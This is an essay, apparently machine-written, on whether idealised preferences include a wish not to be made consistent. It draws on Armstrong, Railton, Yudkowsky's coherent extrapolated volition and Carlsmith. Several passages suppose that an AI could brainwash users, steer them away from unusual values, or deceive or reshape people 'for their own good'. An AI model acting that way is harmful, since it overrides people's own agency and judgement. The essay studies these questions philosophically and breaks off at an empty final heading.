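# Whether idealised human preferences include preferences about one's own agency and consistency

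## The question, where it arose and the terms it needs

Some proposals for aligning artificial intelligence (AI) with human wishes would have a system act on what people would want if, for example, they had better information, reflected for longer or made fewer errors, rather than on what they want today. These hypothetical wants are a person's idealised preferences. The best-known such proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, from an essay of that name by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004).

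People want things that conflict, and idealising their preferences usually involves resolving the conflicts. But a person might prefer to remain someone with conflicting wants, or at least to resolve the conflicts themselves. It is unclear whether this preference would survive idealisation, and whether it is stable enough for an AI system to learn and respect as a value.

### The 2017 exchange

The question arose in June 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) noted that hardly anyone sees harm in a pleasant ten-minute conversation with somebody who disagrees with them, but most people do see harm in brainwashing someone into total obedience. No human can currently brainwash most people in a ten-minute conversation, but an AI might be able to. Armstrong warned that people's approval of short conversations is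 a poor guide to that situation, because it may rest on an assumption about what a short conversation can do.

Consistency came up in the comments under *New circumstances, new values?*, not in the post itself. One commenter observed that religious fundamentalism, political activism, effective altruism and similar movements keep turning loosely organised people into self-proclaimed consequentialists, who judge each action by how far it advances their goals. People seldom become like this on their own. So a procedure for extracting someone's "true consequentialist preferences" would be "at least partially about adding stuff that wasn't previously there". The commenter thought this might still benefit people, but saw no reason to assume it would. People who settle for good enough often seem happy, and after the procedure they might find that they could not escape their own goals and always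 lived for the future. They could in principle adopt a goal that a relaxed life serves best, but the commenter suspected that many procedures would make this unlikely, and mentioned that learning more philosophy had already ruled out some options.

Another commenter agreed and went further, claiming that if a superintelligent AI correctly calculated people's extrapolated preferences, "they would precisely include not being made into agents." The commenter gave no argument for this. If it is true, it is awkward for anyone building such a system, because the procedure, done properly, would produce an instruction not to carry out one of its own steps on the person.

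Some commenters in the thread did not accept the premise. One objected that evolution strongly favours consequentialism, since for most of human history dying was easy and failing to plan was dangerous. If so, people are already closer to being consistent agents, and less would have to be added to make them so. Another claimed that people have a strong and consistent preference against any reduction of their agency, except where they expect the loss to serve their long-term values. "Agency" there means the power to decide for oneself, while the "agents" of the earlier reply are single-minded pursuers of a goal. A person can therefore coherently refuse to become such an agent on the ground that they would lose their agency.

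### The hundred-year case

Three days later, Armstrong gave an example in *Humans are not agents*. A person does not want to live beyond a hundred, but they want to live until next year and will predictably want to live one more year every year they are alive. Together, these yearly wants amount to wanting to live forever. At forty the person can act on both this want and the want not to live beyond a hundred, but the two will predictably conflict at ninety-nine.

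Asking the person how they would like to settle the matter may not help, because Armstrong argues that they may have no settled view and that the framing of the question can give them one. Suppose somebody else keeps this person's diary and must arrange a meeting with one of two philosophers. Professor R. T. Long recommends following long-term preferences, while Paul Kurtz recommends attending to short-term ones. The person will argue for a while with whichever philosopher they meet first, then accept the advice and never change their mind, even if they later meet the other. Whoever keeps the diary therefore decides what the person will want, and an AI that helps people while learning their preferences would make many such decisions.

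### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison in which somebody ranks one thing above another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this leaves a lot open, because a preference can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. These may well differ for a person aged ninety-nine, who might choose another year of life and still judge that a hundred is enough.

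A meta-preference is a preference about preferences. A reply under *Humans are not agents* gives the example "my long term needs take precedence over my short term desires". The wish not to have one's conflicting wants replaced by a single ranking is also a meta-preference, so Armstrong's doubt applies to it. The wish may be half-formed, and it may depend on who asks.

A consistent agent is one whose choices obey the axioms of rational choice theory. Three of them matter most.

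- **Completeness** requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Somebody deciding whether to emigrate from a democracy where they risk poverty to a secure country without political freedom may be unable to do either.
- **Transitivity** requires rankings to carry over: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbours rates them equal all along the row, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.
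- **Independence** requires that mixing two options with the same third possibility leaves their order alone. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee should also prefer a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences obey these axioms and a technical condition of continuity, a utility function can represent them. The function assigns a number *u*(*x*) to each outcome *x*. A gamble that yields outcome *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ has an expected utility of Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ), and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The utilities are derived from the agent's choices. As Yudkowsky put it, in the original mathematics "wanting is deduced from deciding, not the other way around."

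Extrapolation is the procedure that works out idealised preferences from present attitudes. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A, although the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and wants to help should give him box B. Extrapolation corrects Fred's false belief about where the diamond is and leaves his desire for it unchanged.

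The hundred-year case is harder because the person has made no such mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps in a person's preferences by how one could fill them. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, which extrapolation can discover by adding knowledge or reflection. Others have several, and nothing in the person yet determines which they will reach. Others have none, because the person cannot weigh the considerations against each other. The person in Armstrong's example has a gap with two resolutions, one for each philosopher. Returning a single answer for them involves a choice that their preferences don't determine, which is close to what the first commenter meant by adding stuff.

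Value learning covers the methods by which an AI system infers what people value and acts on the result. Many of these methods assume that a person roughly maximises some utility function, and look for the function that best explains the person's behaviour. Another forum post, *Humans aren't agents*, uses a thermostat to argue against this assumption. A thermostat could be described as wanting the whole house warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, it does nothing to clear them, and it then behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor warm. Each description is a model that predicts well in some surroundings, and neither is what the thermostat really wants. The post argues that descriptions of human wants have the same status. A commenter answered that people, unlike thermostats, can introspect on their desires, and that a good model of those desires must include this ability.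 The objection has particular weight for preferences about one's own agency, since a thermostat has no preferences about how it is altered.

### What a person might object to

"Not being made into agents" could express several complaints, and they call for different remedies.

A person may object to being changed by someone else. A commenter in the 2017 thread noted that many people voluntarily attend group events with effects much like brainwashing, while most people condemn brainwashing someone against their will. The difference is who made the decision. An AI could meet this objection by asking permission.

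The process of change is a separate matter. A person who agrees to a ten-minute conversation has agreed to talk, and can reasonably complain if it changes them in a way that bypasses their judgement or happens too fast for them to stop it. A slower and more open method might satisfy them.

A person can also object to the consistent self that results, out of worry that they would be content but no longer able to escape their goals. They would then refuse consistency even if they could reach it gradually, by their own efforts, through good arguments. Only this objection directly supports the claim that idealised preferences would include staying inconsistent. The other two also express preferences about agency, one about making one's own decisions and the other about how one's mind may be changed, but a person could hold both and still be glad to end up consistent.

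Parenthood helps to separate a change in values from a gain in consistency. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* (2021) uses it as an example of a choice that people know is very likely to change their values. Some who were fairly indifferent to raising a child become completely devoted to it. Many people willingly become parents, so they can hardly object to every change in their values. But nobody supposes that parenthood gives people fewer conflicting wants, only different ones, so their willingness is little evidence about whether they would want to become more consistent.

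### A consistent description and a consistent person

An AI that needs a consistent ranking to plan does not need the person it serves to have one. In the discussion under *Humans are not agents*, a reply describes the hundred-year person as having a mixture of preferences, conditional on which philosopher they meet first. That description is consistent even though the person remains undecided. Armstrong's later method for synthesising one utility function from a person's many partial preferences also produces a description, and someone could use it without changing anyone.

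It is easy to find a utility function that fits a person's choices, which limits what one can infer from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that values apples above oranges explains the purchases, but so does a degenerate one that gives a value of one to exactly that sequence. One cannot tell from the purchases which function describes the person's preferences, and the fact that some function fits is not evidence that the person is consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that utility functions can at best approximate human preferences, because experiments have found people whose preferences are actually incomplete.

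So an AI can use a utility function and still respect a person's preference against being made consistent. The function could rank highly those futures in which the person still has mixed feelings. But the AI would violate the preference if it changed the person to match the function. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice than in theory, because acting on a description of a person can change that person. The keeper of the diary may have a neutral model of someone who could go either way, but must still book one of the philosophers, and that choice may sway the person.

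### Three senses of "stable"

Whether a wish about one's own agency is stable enough to count as a value depends on what the wish has to withstand.

A preference is *stable over time* if the person gives much the same answer later. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research finding that hunger, arousal and scarcity shift people's short-term wants, while their commitments about who they are last longer. If wishes about agency belong with those commitments, they would probably be reasonably stable too.

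A preference is *stable under reflection* if it survives extrapolation. Steadier answers after careful thought may not be evidence of this, because the reflection may have created the preference. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to weigh trade-offs produced more stable statements of preference, and takes the view that in new contexts preferences form during reflection.

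A preference is *stable under influence* if it stays the same when the person who holds it deals with a system that could gain by changing it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, examines a related question. In some of its tests, a simulated user holds a very unusual value, such as a concern with palindromes, and acting on it would mean giving up something conventional, such as money. The tests record whether the assistant goes along with the value or steers the user towards the money. This measures how hard assistants push, so it doesn't show how well people resist.

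Armstrong's example shows how far these can diverge. The person's view never changes after the first meeting, so it is as stable over time as a preference could be. Yet the diary determined which view they came to hold. They would have reached either view by arguing with a philosopher, so that kind of reflection does not select between the two.

### Evidence about a preference nobody can observe

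No one has undergone the full improvement that these proposals imagine, so every kind of evidence about idealised preferences is indirect.

A theory's definition of idealisation settles part of the question. If the theory counts coherence as one of the improvements, the idealised preferences will be consistent whatever the person wanted beforehand, and the remaining dispute is whether coherence should count as an improvement. Philosophical argument can establish that a well-informed, clear-headed person could refuse consistency without making a mistake, but not how many people would.

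Formal results depend on their premises, as the best-known argument for transitivity, the money pump, shows. A collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. A dealer can trade her from A to C to B and back to A indefinitely, collecting thirty cents each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this works only if she is always willing to pay something for the next swap, regardless of the trades she has already made. A collector who remembers her earlier trades may stop trading and still have circular preferences.

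Experiments are the closest we can come to observing idealisation, since an experimenter can show people that their choices conflict and see how they respond. But this prompts only a little reflection, and asking the question itself influences people. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the odds are identical. They also report that choosing something changes what people want mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Few people have considered whether they want to be consistent agents, so their first answers are likely to reflect weak or uncertain preferences.

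Surveys and field data cover more people, and field data can record decisions with real consequences, but both measure people's current preferences rather than their idealised ones. A refusal alone also doesn't reveal the person's reason. Someone who turns down a drug or device that would alter their mind may distrust the company that makes it, dislike the method, or want to remain the person they are, and only the last is a preference about their own consistency. Models of value learning can show what a given algorithm would infer about a person and then do to them, but the modeller chooses that person's preferences, including any about their own agency.

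## What theories of idealised preference imply about consistency

Philosophers developed the theory of idealised preferences well before anyone proposed using it in AI. They wanted to explain what is good for a person by appealing only to that person's wants. Because people often want things out of ignorance or confusion, the philosophers used idealised wants instead of actual ones. They disagree about what the idealisation should include, and what a theory implies about consistency depends largely on that choice.

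### Full information and ideal advisers

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person confronts it repeatedly and vividly with the facts and with logic. A desire that depends on a false belief would fade under this treatment, but two conflicting desires could both survive if neither rests on a mistake. Someone with no false beliefs could want to stay in their home village all their life and also want to see the world. It would be illogical for them to believe that both will happen, but not to want both.

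According to David Lewis's 1989 theory, something is a value if we would desire to desire it, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. This is compatible with wanting to keep two conflicting desires. Whether a person would want this depends on how they respond when they imagine, in detail, living with a single settled aim and living without one.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gave the improved person the role of an adviser. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. He calls the resulting person A+, and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find themselves in A's position. On his account, whatever would satisfy such a want is good for A. He asks what A+ would want for A because the two may need different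 things. For example, A+ has no use for further information but may well want A to seek more.

His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them instead.

Railton does require some consistency of the adviser, A+, but not of A. A+ must reason faultlessly about means and ends, and must be able to rank what is better and worse for A, which would be impossible if A+'s preferences were circular. Suppose that Lonnie is also torn between going home and travelling on. Lonnie-Plus may have a settled view of how each choice would turn out and still want Lonnie to keep both wants. Just as Lonnie-Plus allows for Lonnie's distaste for clear liquids, Lonnie-Plus would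 have to allow for how much Lonnie would hate having his mind made up for him, and for how well he would live afterwards. Lonnie-Plus can therefore rank Lonnie's staying torn above his having one settled want, and the ranking can still be consistent.

On Railton's theory, whether consistency is good for someone depends on that person's psychology and circumstances. He doesn't rule out odd results, because rather unappealing things may be essential to some people's flourishing. Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes the theory as grounding a person's good in natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. On that reading, Lonnie's present opinion about being made consistent is one of many facts about him, and it could be wrong.

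Railton also allows that A+ might find several different sets of wants equally appealing for A, in which case A's good is plural. If one of those sets contains the conflict and another doesn't, the theory gives no reason to move A from the first to the second.

### Whether the adviser can speak for the person

An adviser is useful only if they understand the person's situation and care about it in the right way. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single point of view could take in all the lives a person might lead. What some lives are like depends partly on what the person living them has never known or felt. An adviser who remembers other lives cannot experience such a life as the person living it would, and an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next cannot compare them. For example, part of being torn is not knowing how one will decide, but A+, the idealised adviser, does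 know.

Sobel also suggested that an adviser might see the actual person much as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Such an adviser would be unlikely to defer to the person's wish to be left as they are.

In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned the authority of a fully informed adviser. Giving someone full information might require changing their character and capacities so much that the resulting adviser no longer shared the outlook of the person being advised. That person could then reasonably ask why the adviser's opinion should count. If the advice gets its authority from the person's acceptance of the adviser, the theory has to rely on the actual person's attitudes after all, including their attitude to being made consistent.

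Railton's account contains some replies. Because A+ has to consider being in A's position, with A's limitations, contempt for those limitations is partly irrelevant. Railton also thought that the long route from A to A+ might be a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on what the person wants, as when Lonnie learns about milk. But he called it a big "if" whether the changes could come in any order with the same result. In Armstrong's hundred-year case the order does matter, because everything depends on which philosopher the person meets first.

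Railton himself raised the remaining difficulty, which is that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside their own desires when considering what they would want as A. He regarded this as a problem of measurement, since even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to change the preferences they report, and he thought it called for caution more than scepticism. The problem matters particularly for consistency, because if the process that creates A+ removes A's conflicts, it may also remove any attachment A had to them. A+'s advice to settle the conflicts would then be largely an effect of the process.

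### Where consistency is a premise

Other theorists require consistency outright. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) describe the usual refinements to the theory that a person's life goes better the more their preferences are satisfied. Somebody might prefer ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream. But their life cannot go better with ice cream than with pie, with pie than with cake, and with cake than with ice cream. So the theory uses the preferences the person would have if they were fully informed and rational, where being rational at least excludes such cycles.

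Suppose a theorist requires idealised preferences to obey all the consistency axioms, and a person has two conflicting wants but also prefers that nobody replace them with a single ranking. Completeness forces the procedure to rank one want above the other or declare them equal, and either result replaces the conflict with a ranking. The person's preference against this cannot prevent it, because the requirement applies to everyone regardless of what they want. The person's idealised preferences are consistent by assumption, so their consistency is no evidence of what the person would have chosen.

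The further preference could still survive as one item in the ranking, because the axioms restrict only how comparisons fit together. None of them rules out the judgement that it is better for the actual person to stay torn. This is again the position of Railton's adviser. But it protects the person's conflict less if the theorist treats the idealised ranking as simply what the person wants, because idealisation has already removed the conflict between the two original wants.

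Another theorist might make only those improvements that the person would welcome. This procedure settles conflicts between the person's wants if they want them settled, and leaves the conflicts in place if they want to keep them. Two people with the same conflicting wants can therefore get different answers. Each answer reflects the person's present attitude to their conflicts, including whatever is wrong with that attitude.

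Many theories fall between these two. The condition that Greaves and Lederman describe is much weaker than the full set of axioms, since a person who cannot compare two careers has no cyclic preferences and may meet it. They also report that theorists disagree about how far idealisation may go. Some require idealised preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others allow those values to change. If a wish to remain torn is among someone's fundamental values, theorists who hold such values fixed must keep it and may then have to give up some of the axioms.

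The logic of "better off than" rules out cycles, so a theory of well-being needs a description of the person's good that contains none. This doesn't show that the person would gain by removing cycles from their own preferences.

In 2005, David Enoch challenged the use of idealisation by theorists who hold that a person's wants determine what is good for them. We ask somebody with a good watch and good eyesight for the time because there is a fact about the time and such a person is likely to get it right. These theorists cannot justify idealisation in this way, because on their view there is no independent fact for the improved wants to track. The challenge is especially strong for consistency, because a conflict between two wants does not prove an error in the way that a contradiction between two beliefs does.

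Sobel, who by then defended theories of this kind, replied in 2009 that they do have a reason to idealise, because we want things for what they are actually like and so it makes sense to consult wants based on accurate information. That is a good reason to tell Lonnie about the milk, but it supports only the informational part of idealisation. A person can know exactly what two options are like and still want both, so anyone who also requires consistency needs another argument for it.

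### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

In his proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky uses "coherence" for agreement between people, where many individuals' extrapolated wishes coincide without strong opposition. Despite its name, then, the proposal mostly doesn't belong with the theories that stipulate consistency. Yudkowsky calls contradictions within one person "muddle". For example, someone is muddled if they wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if given one, but would complain indignantly if they didn't get one. He also defines "spread" as how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and "distance" as how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as they are now.

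The clauses in his definition affect inner conflict in different ways. "Knew more" and "thought faster" correct mistakes. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. These two clauses remove any conflict that rests on ignorance or hasty thinking, but leave other conflicts in place.

The clause "more the people we wished we were" resolves conflicts of value. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, and rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts other people. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The procedure predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years, and then works out what Fred would want if he had less hatred. That Fred would be horrified at his earlier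 self, so the procedure leaves the murder out of his volition.

Fred ends up more consistent than he began because he wished to be free of hatred. Without a wish of that kind, there would be no basis in the clause for favouring his principles over his hatred. The clause makes people consistent only to the extent that they wish to be, so a person who wished to remain torn would stay torn in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky writes that any human is "inconsistent under reflection", which he explains as having parts of oneself that one would change if one could. Someone can be inconsistent in this sense and still want to keep many of their conflicts. He adds that the clause can make a person less predictable, because someone unsure what kind of person to become may also be unsure about many other decisions.

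The clause "had grown up farther together" brings in other people, since nobody forms their wishes alone. The worry from the 2017 thread, that movements turn loosely organised people into single-minded ones, would apply here. An extrapolation that includes centuries of argument and persuasion might include a good deal of this effect. Yudkowsky allows the procedure to ignore social influences that people would judge not worth following, so the outcome again depends on what they think of the influence.

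The next two clauses concern where predictions converge and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". If the extrapolation cannot predict what people will decide, the system should leave the options open and wait. It should also give muddled wishes less weight, so that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The procedure therefore discounts inconsistent wishes without repairing them, and a person who is torn about a matter has less say in it. But Yudkowsky assesses muddle within a particular domain. Someone can be torn between two ways of life and still be entirely clear that they don't want anyone else to choose for them, and that second wish should count in full.

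Yudkowsky also wanted the procedure to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no'", so that preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. This rule would favour a preference against being made consistent, because that preference is a refusal. By the time he finished the essay, Yudkowsky was less sure of the rule. He reclassified it, along with his other rules about coherence and influence, as a feature that people might want in the world they end up living in, but that the initial procedure need not include.

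The final clauses apply the person's wishes to the procedure itself. Before working out Fred's volition, the system checks whether Fred would want a given desire included in it. It can also rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. Yudkowsky describes this as a built-in escape hatch, by which the system becomes something else or shuts down in an orderly way if people's extrapolated volitions include a wish not to have those volitions put into effect.

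The commenter claimed in 2017 that correctly extrapolated preferences "would precisely include not being made into agents". The proposal can handle this result because the extrapolation happens in a model, so the system can learn that Fred would rather not be made into an agent without changing Fred himself. But we cannot tell from the proposal in advance whether the commenter was right, because that depends on the wishes people start with and on which wishes the procedure uses first.

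### Three ways to choose the procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what could make one idealisation procedure the right one. He points out that the problem hardly arises for an agent that is already consistent. If a robot had "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its program, one could make it better informed and more intelligent while checking that the slot stayed the same. People have no such slot, so the procedure has to start with someone whose wants are jumbled and produce coherent values that are in some sense the right ones for that person.

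Carlsmith thinks the idea of idealised preference owes some of its appeal to easy cases. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. He is simply mistaken about how to get what he wants. Francene, by contrast, prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap holiday tickets accordingly. If she noticed her losses, she would settle on a single order, but she could not work out from facts about the cities which preference to give up.

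Full information is the most promising way to specify the idealisation procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, because a fully informed person knows every fact. But it leaves the result indeterminate, since reading the same books in a different order might lead the same person to very different values. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether their ideal self would read it, and after reading it, they would say yes. Information also doesn't resolve conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake, so someone who can't work out how to weigh these from what they know now still couldn't if they knew everything. A theorist can get a definite answer by adding conditions such as calm, empathy or a taste for simple principles, but each is a value judgement that somebody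 has to justify, and so is a requirement of consistency.

Another way to choose an idealisation procedure is to defer to the person's actual attitudes, as Yudkowsky does with the people we wished we were. Carlsmith objects that people may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, and a group that disagrees about how to vote can't settle the matter by voting, because it would first have to agree on a voting method. Even if the person has a clear view, it is unclear why that view should determine the procedure. For example, Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most theorists would discard the first desire and keep the second, but a desire doesn't obviously have more authority because it is about another desire.

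Carlsmith raises the same doubt about consistency. Suppose someone's views about idealisation put great weight on coherence, and achieving it would mean abandoning several things they want. He asks why coherence should be a hard constraint, able to eliminate other values entirely, rather than one value to weigh among the rest. He thinks there is more to be said for giving it a special place, but he doesn't make that case in the passage. The same objection applies to a preference against being made consistent. That is a meta-preference too, and if meta-preferences have no automatic authority, it cannot simply overrule a person's wish to resolve a particular conflict.

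Another problem is that if present attitudes fix the procedure, nothing could show those attitudes to be mistaken. Yet people do reconsider them. Someone who endorses a method of reflection may decide it is at fault after learning that they would lose something they cherish by following it.

Using a person's idealised attitudes to choose the idealisation procedure is circular, because one already needs a procedure to know what those attitudes are. Carlsmith also objects to choosing a procedure on the grounds that whoever goes through it approves of it afterwards, because such approval is far too easy to produce. Anyone able to brainwash him into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment.

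When a procedure changes how consistent people's preferences are, their approval afterwards counts for very little. People whose conflicts had been removed would probably be sincerely glad, since they would no longer have the wants that gave them reason to object, but people whose attachment to their conflicts had been strengthened would probably be sincerely glad too.

The same weakness affects the standard of "reflective endorsement" that Kanwal and Tran propose for AI systems. They measure how dissatisfied a person is with the course of events, judged by the preferences they hold at the end. This is a sensible check on a system that satisfies impulses people later regret. But if the system has replaced someone's conflicting wants along the way, the final preferences are the replacements, and the measured dissatisfaction may be close to zero. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends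 on when one measures, and endorsement is not the only constraint in their framework.

Yudkowsky tried to avoid circularity by fixing the order of the questions. He wrote that it makes no sense to ask how someone would define "flongy" if they were flongier. But one can ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then use that definition to ask again, and continue until the answers stop changing. This removes the circularity, though the answer may depend on the starting definition. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and he was content with any that gave people a good world to live in. That is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether they would choose to be consistent, because a process that settles on consistency and one that settles on leaving people alone could both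 meet that standard.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested improving oneself in small steps, each of which the previous self approves. Carlsmith agreed that one could reasonably defer to the result. Small steps give the person repeated chances to refuse, so they protect agency better than a single large change. They don't guarantee a unique result, and the same reader observed that different processes could balance an incoherent person's conflicting desires differently.

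Carlsmith also considers the hope that most reasonable idealisation procedures would roughly agree. None of his plausible idealised selves wants to spend its life eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about much else. Agreement about consistency is likely to be partial. Almost any improved version of Francene would stop paying to go round in a circle, but it is much less likely that every improved version of a person would want a complete ranking of everything they care about.

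Carlsmith himself concludes that idealised selves are advisers whom a person may choose to follow. A friend of his was distressed at the thought of having an idealised self like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and whatever in him had produced it. On this view, someone who learned that every version of their idealised self wanted them to be consistent could still decline without making a mistake, and could equally choose consistency if their idealised selves advised against it.

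### Recent doubts about extrapolation as a target

Several recent papers on AI alignment conclude that a system should not aim at extrapolated preferences. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that it is not very useful to think of humanity as having a hidden goal for AI to discover and help achieve, and treats coherent extrapolated volition as perhaps the most perfect expression of that idea. If there is no hidden goal, there may also be no fact about whether people would ultimately want to be consistent, only the views they come to hold.

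Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise a more practical objection in *Position*. They argue that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down" because the test of correctness is always what humanity would want, so nobody can apply the test without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They instead propose a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for law. In their view, accuracy and competence are already part of knowing more and thinking faster, and can be checked today. The minimum would apply even if idealised humanity wanted to override it.

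A person's consistency is not among the four. Kazeev and Phan say AI should adapt to what people want across a wide area above the minimum, which covers disagreements where no external benchmark makes one side right and neither side violates the minimum. Whether to live with one's conflicts or resolve them seems to belong there. Their minimum would still restrict how a system could change someone. They rule out deceiving people for their own good, so a system could not trick a person into becoming more consistent, even if it expected them to be much better off. It could still use honest persuasion, which is how the person in the hundred-year case came to hold a fixed view.

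*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the aim of helping people live up to their considered goals but insists that users set those goals themselves. It distinguishes consented guidance, in which the user authorises a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces the goals. This gives meta-preferences the priority that Carlsmith questioned, but only for users who choose this, and others could have a system that simply follows their instructions. It also avoids having to predict what an ideal version of the user would say about consistency. The drawback is that the user's present consent decides the matter, and a user who is torn about becoming more consistent may consent one day and refuse the next.

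## Arguments for and against wanting to stay inconsistent

A user who agrees to become more consistent one day and refuses the next may have good reasons both times. The reasons matter because a refusal based on good reasons is more likely to survive idealisation than one based on confusion.

The kind of inconsistency the person wants to keep also matters. People can have wants that cannot all be satisfied, rankings with gaps, or preferences that run in a circle. A reason for keeping one is rarely a reason for keeping the others.

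### Conflicting wants that both respond to something good

Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, describes asking his son how he felt on the last day of elementary school. The boy is happy about the summer but sad to leave his teacher and friends. He has strong reasons for both feelings, and Brunero sees nothing in them to criticise. The next day the boy intends to go for a bike ride, believes he can go only if he does his chores, and doesn't intend to do them. That is irrational, but it has nothing to do with mixed feelings.

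One argument for keeping conflicting wants is that each may respond to something of value. If so, neither is a mistake, and a person has a reason to keep both, because losing one would leave them responding to less of what matters.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can properly want both a thing and its opposite. They say such a person really wants one aspect of each, or that the desires are inappropriate. Marino (2009), in *On essentially conflicting desires*, replies that desires are inconsistent when they cannot all be fulfilled, whatever their logical form. She distinguishes contingent conflicts, such as wanting to hear two concerts on the same evening, which a change of date would resolve, from essential ones, such as wanting to live alone and also at the centre of a large family. Marino argues that essential conflicts are quite common and no worse for a person than contingent ones.

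In two later papers, with abstracts on the directory PhilPeople, Marino extends the argument to attitudes that a person endorses, and denies that rationality requires coherent desires. Coherence may still be useful, and is sometimes morally valuable. One of them discusses Michael Smith, who holds that people have reason to do whatever their fully informed and maximally coherent selves would want them to do. If Marino is right, Smith cannot justify the coherence requirement just by saying that the ideal self is rational.

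These arguments support wanting two incompatible things, but not refusing to rank them. Someone can love both solitude and family life and still decide which matters more in every choice they face, and a utility function can give weight to both.

Anyone defending the gap in the ranking must also assume that the two values cannot be compared. Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a career as a clarinettist and one in law, where neither is better and they are not equally good. If Raz is right, any ranking of the two is false, and a well-informed person would have a reason not to rank them. The assumption is hard to establish, because two careers can also seem incomparable to someone who doesn't know enough about the lives they involve.

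In *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World* (2015), Marino recommends "case consistency", which doesn't require a full ranking of one's values. People set priorities among their values case by case, and judge two cases differently only for a reason they can stand behind. A review of the book objects that somebody could stand behind an absurd reason, such as that lying on a Tuesday differs from lying on a Wednesday. A more systematic thinker would probably notice that this reason didn't fit their other commitments. People who leave their values unsystematised therefore have fewer ways of finding their own mistakes, which is a disadvantage of staying as they are.

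### Whether a consistent life would be worse to live

The satisficer argument from the 2017 thread was that people who settle for good enough often seem happy, and that extracting their "true" goals could end that happiness. But consistency need not do this, because a consistent agent needs a single ranking, not a single goal, and the ranking can put idle afternoons very high. Someone who takes the first decent flat they see may be acting on a perfectly consistent ranking that counts the time and worry of further searching. The commenter under *New circumstances, new values?* partly conceded this, so the worry is a reason to distrust particular extraction procedures rather than consistency itself. It is also unclear whether satisficers are happy because they are inconsistent or because they don't ask for much.

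Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* gives a more specific case. Sergio has been going out with David for a few months. They cook, hike and dance together, but David groans whenever Sergio wants to analyse something. Part of Sergio may love David, and part of him wants to leave. If Sergio would leave once he made up his mind, and he would be miserably lonely with no other romantic prospects, then he is better off ambivalent.

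Feldman and Hazlett think romantic ambivalence is too common to be a minor exception to the advice to be single-minded. They compare that advice to the advice to drive on the right, which works on most of the world's roads, but anyone driving in Britain needs a different rule.

But the result depends on which way Sergio would make up his mind. If he came to love David without reservation, he might be happier than he is now. The case gives him a good reason not to become single-minded before he knows which way he would decide, but much less reason to prefer ambivalence whatever the alternative.

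### Losing something by one's present values

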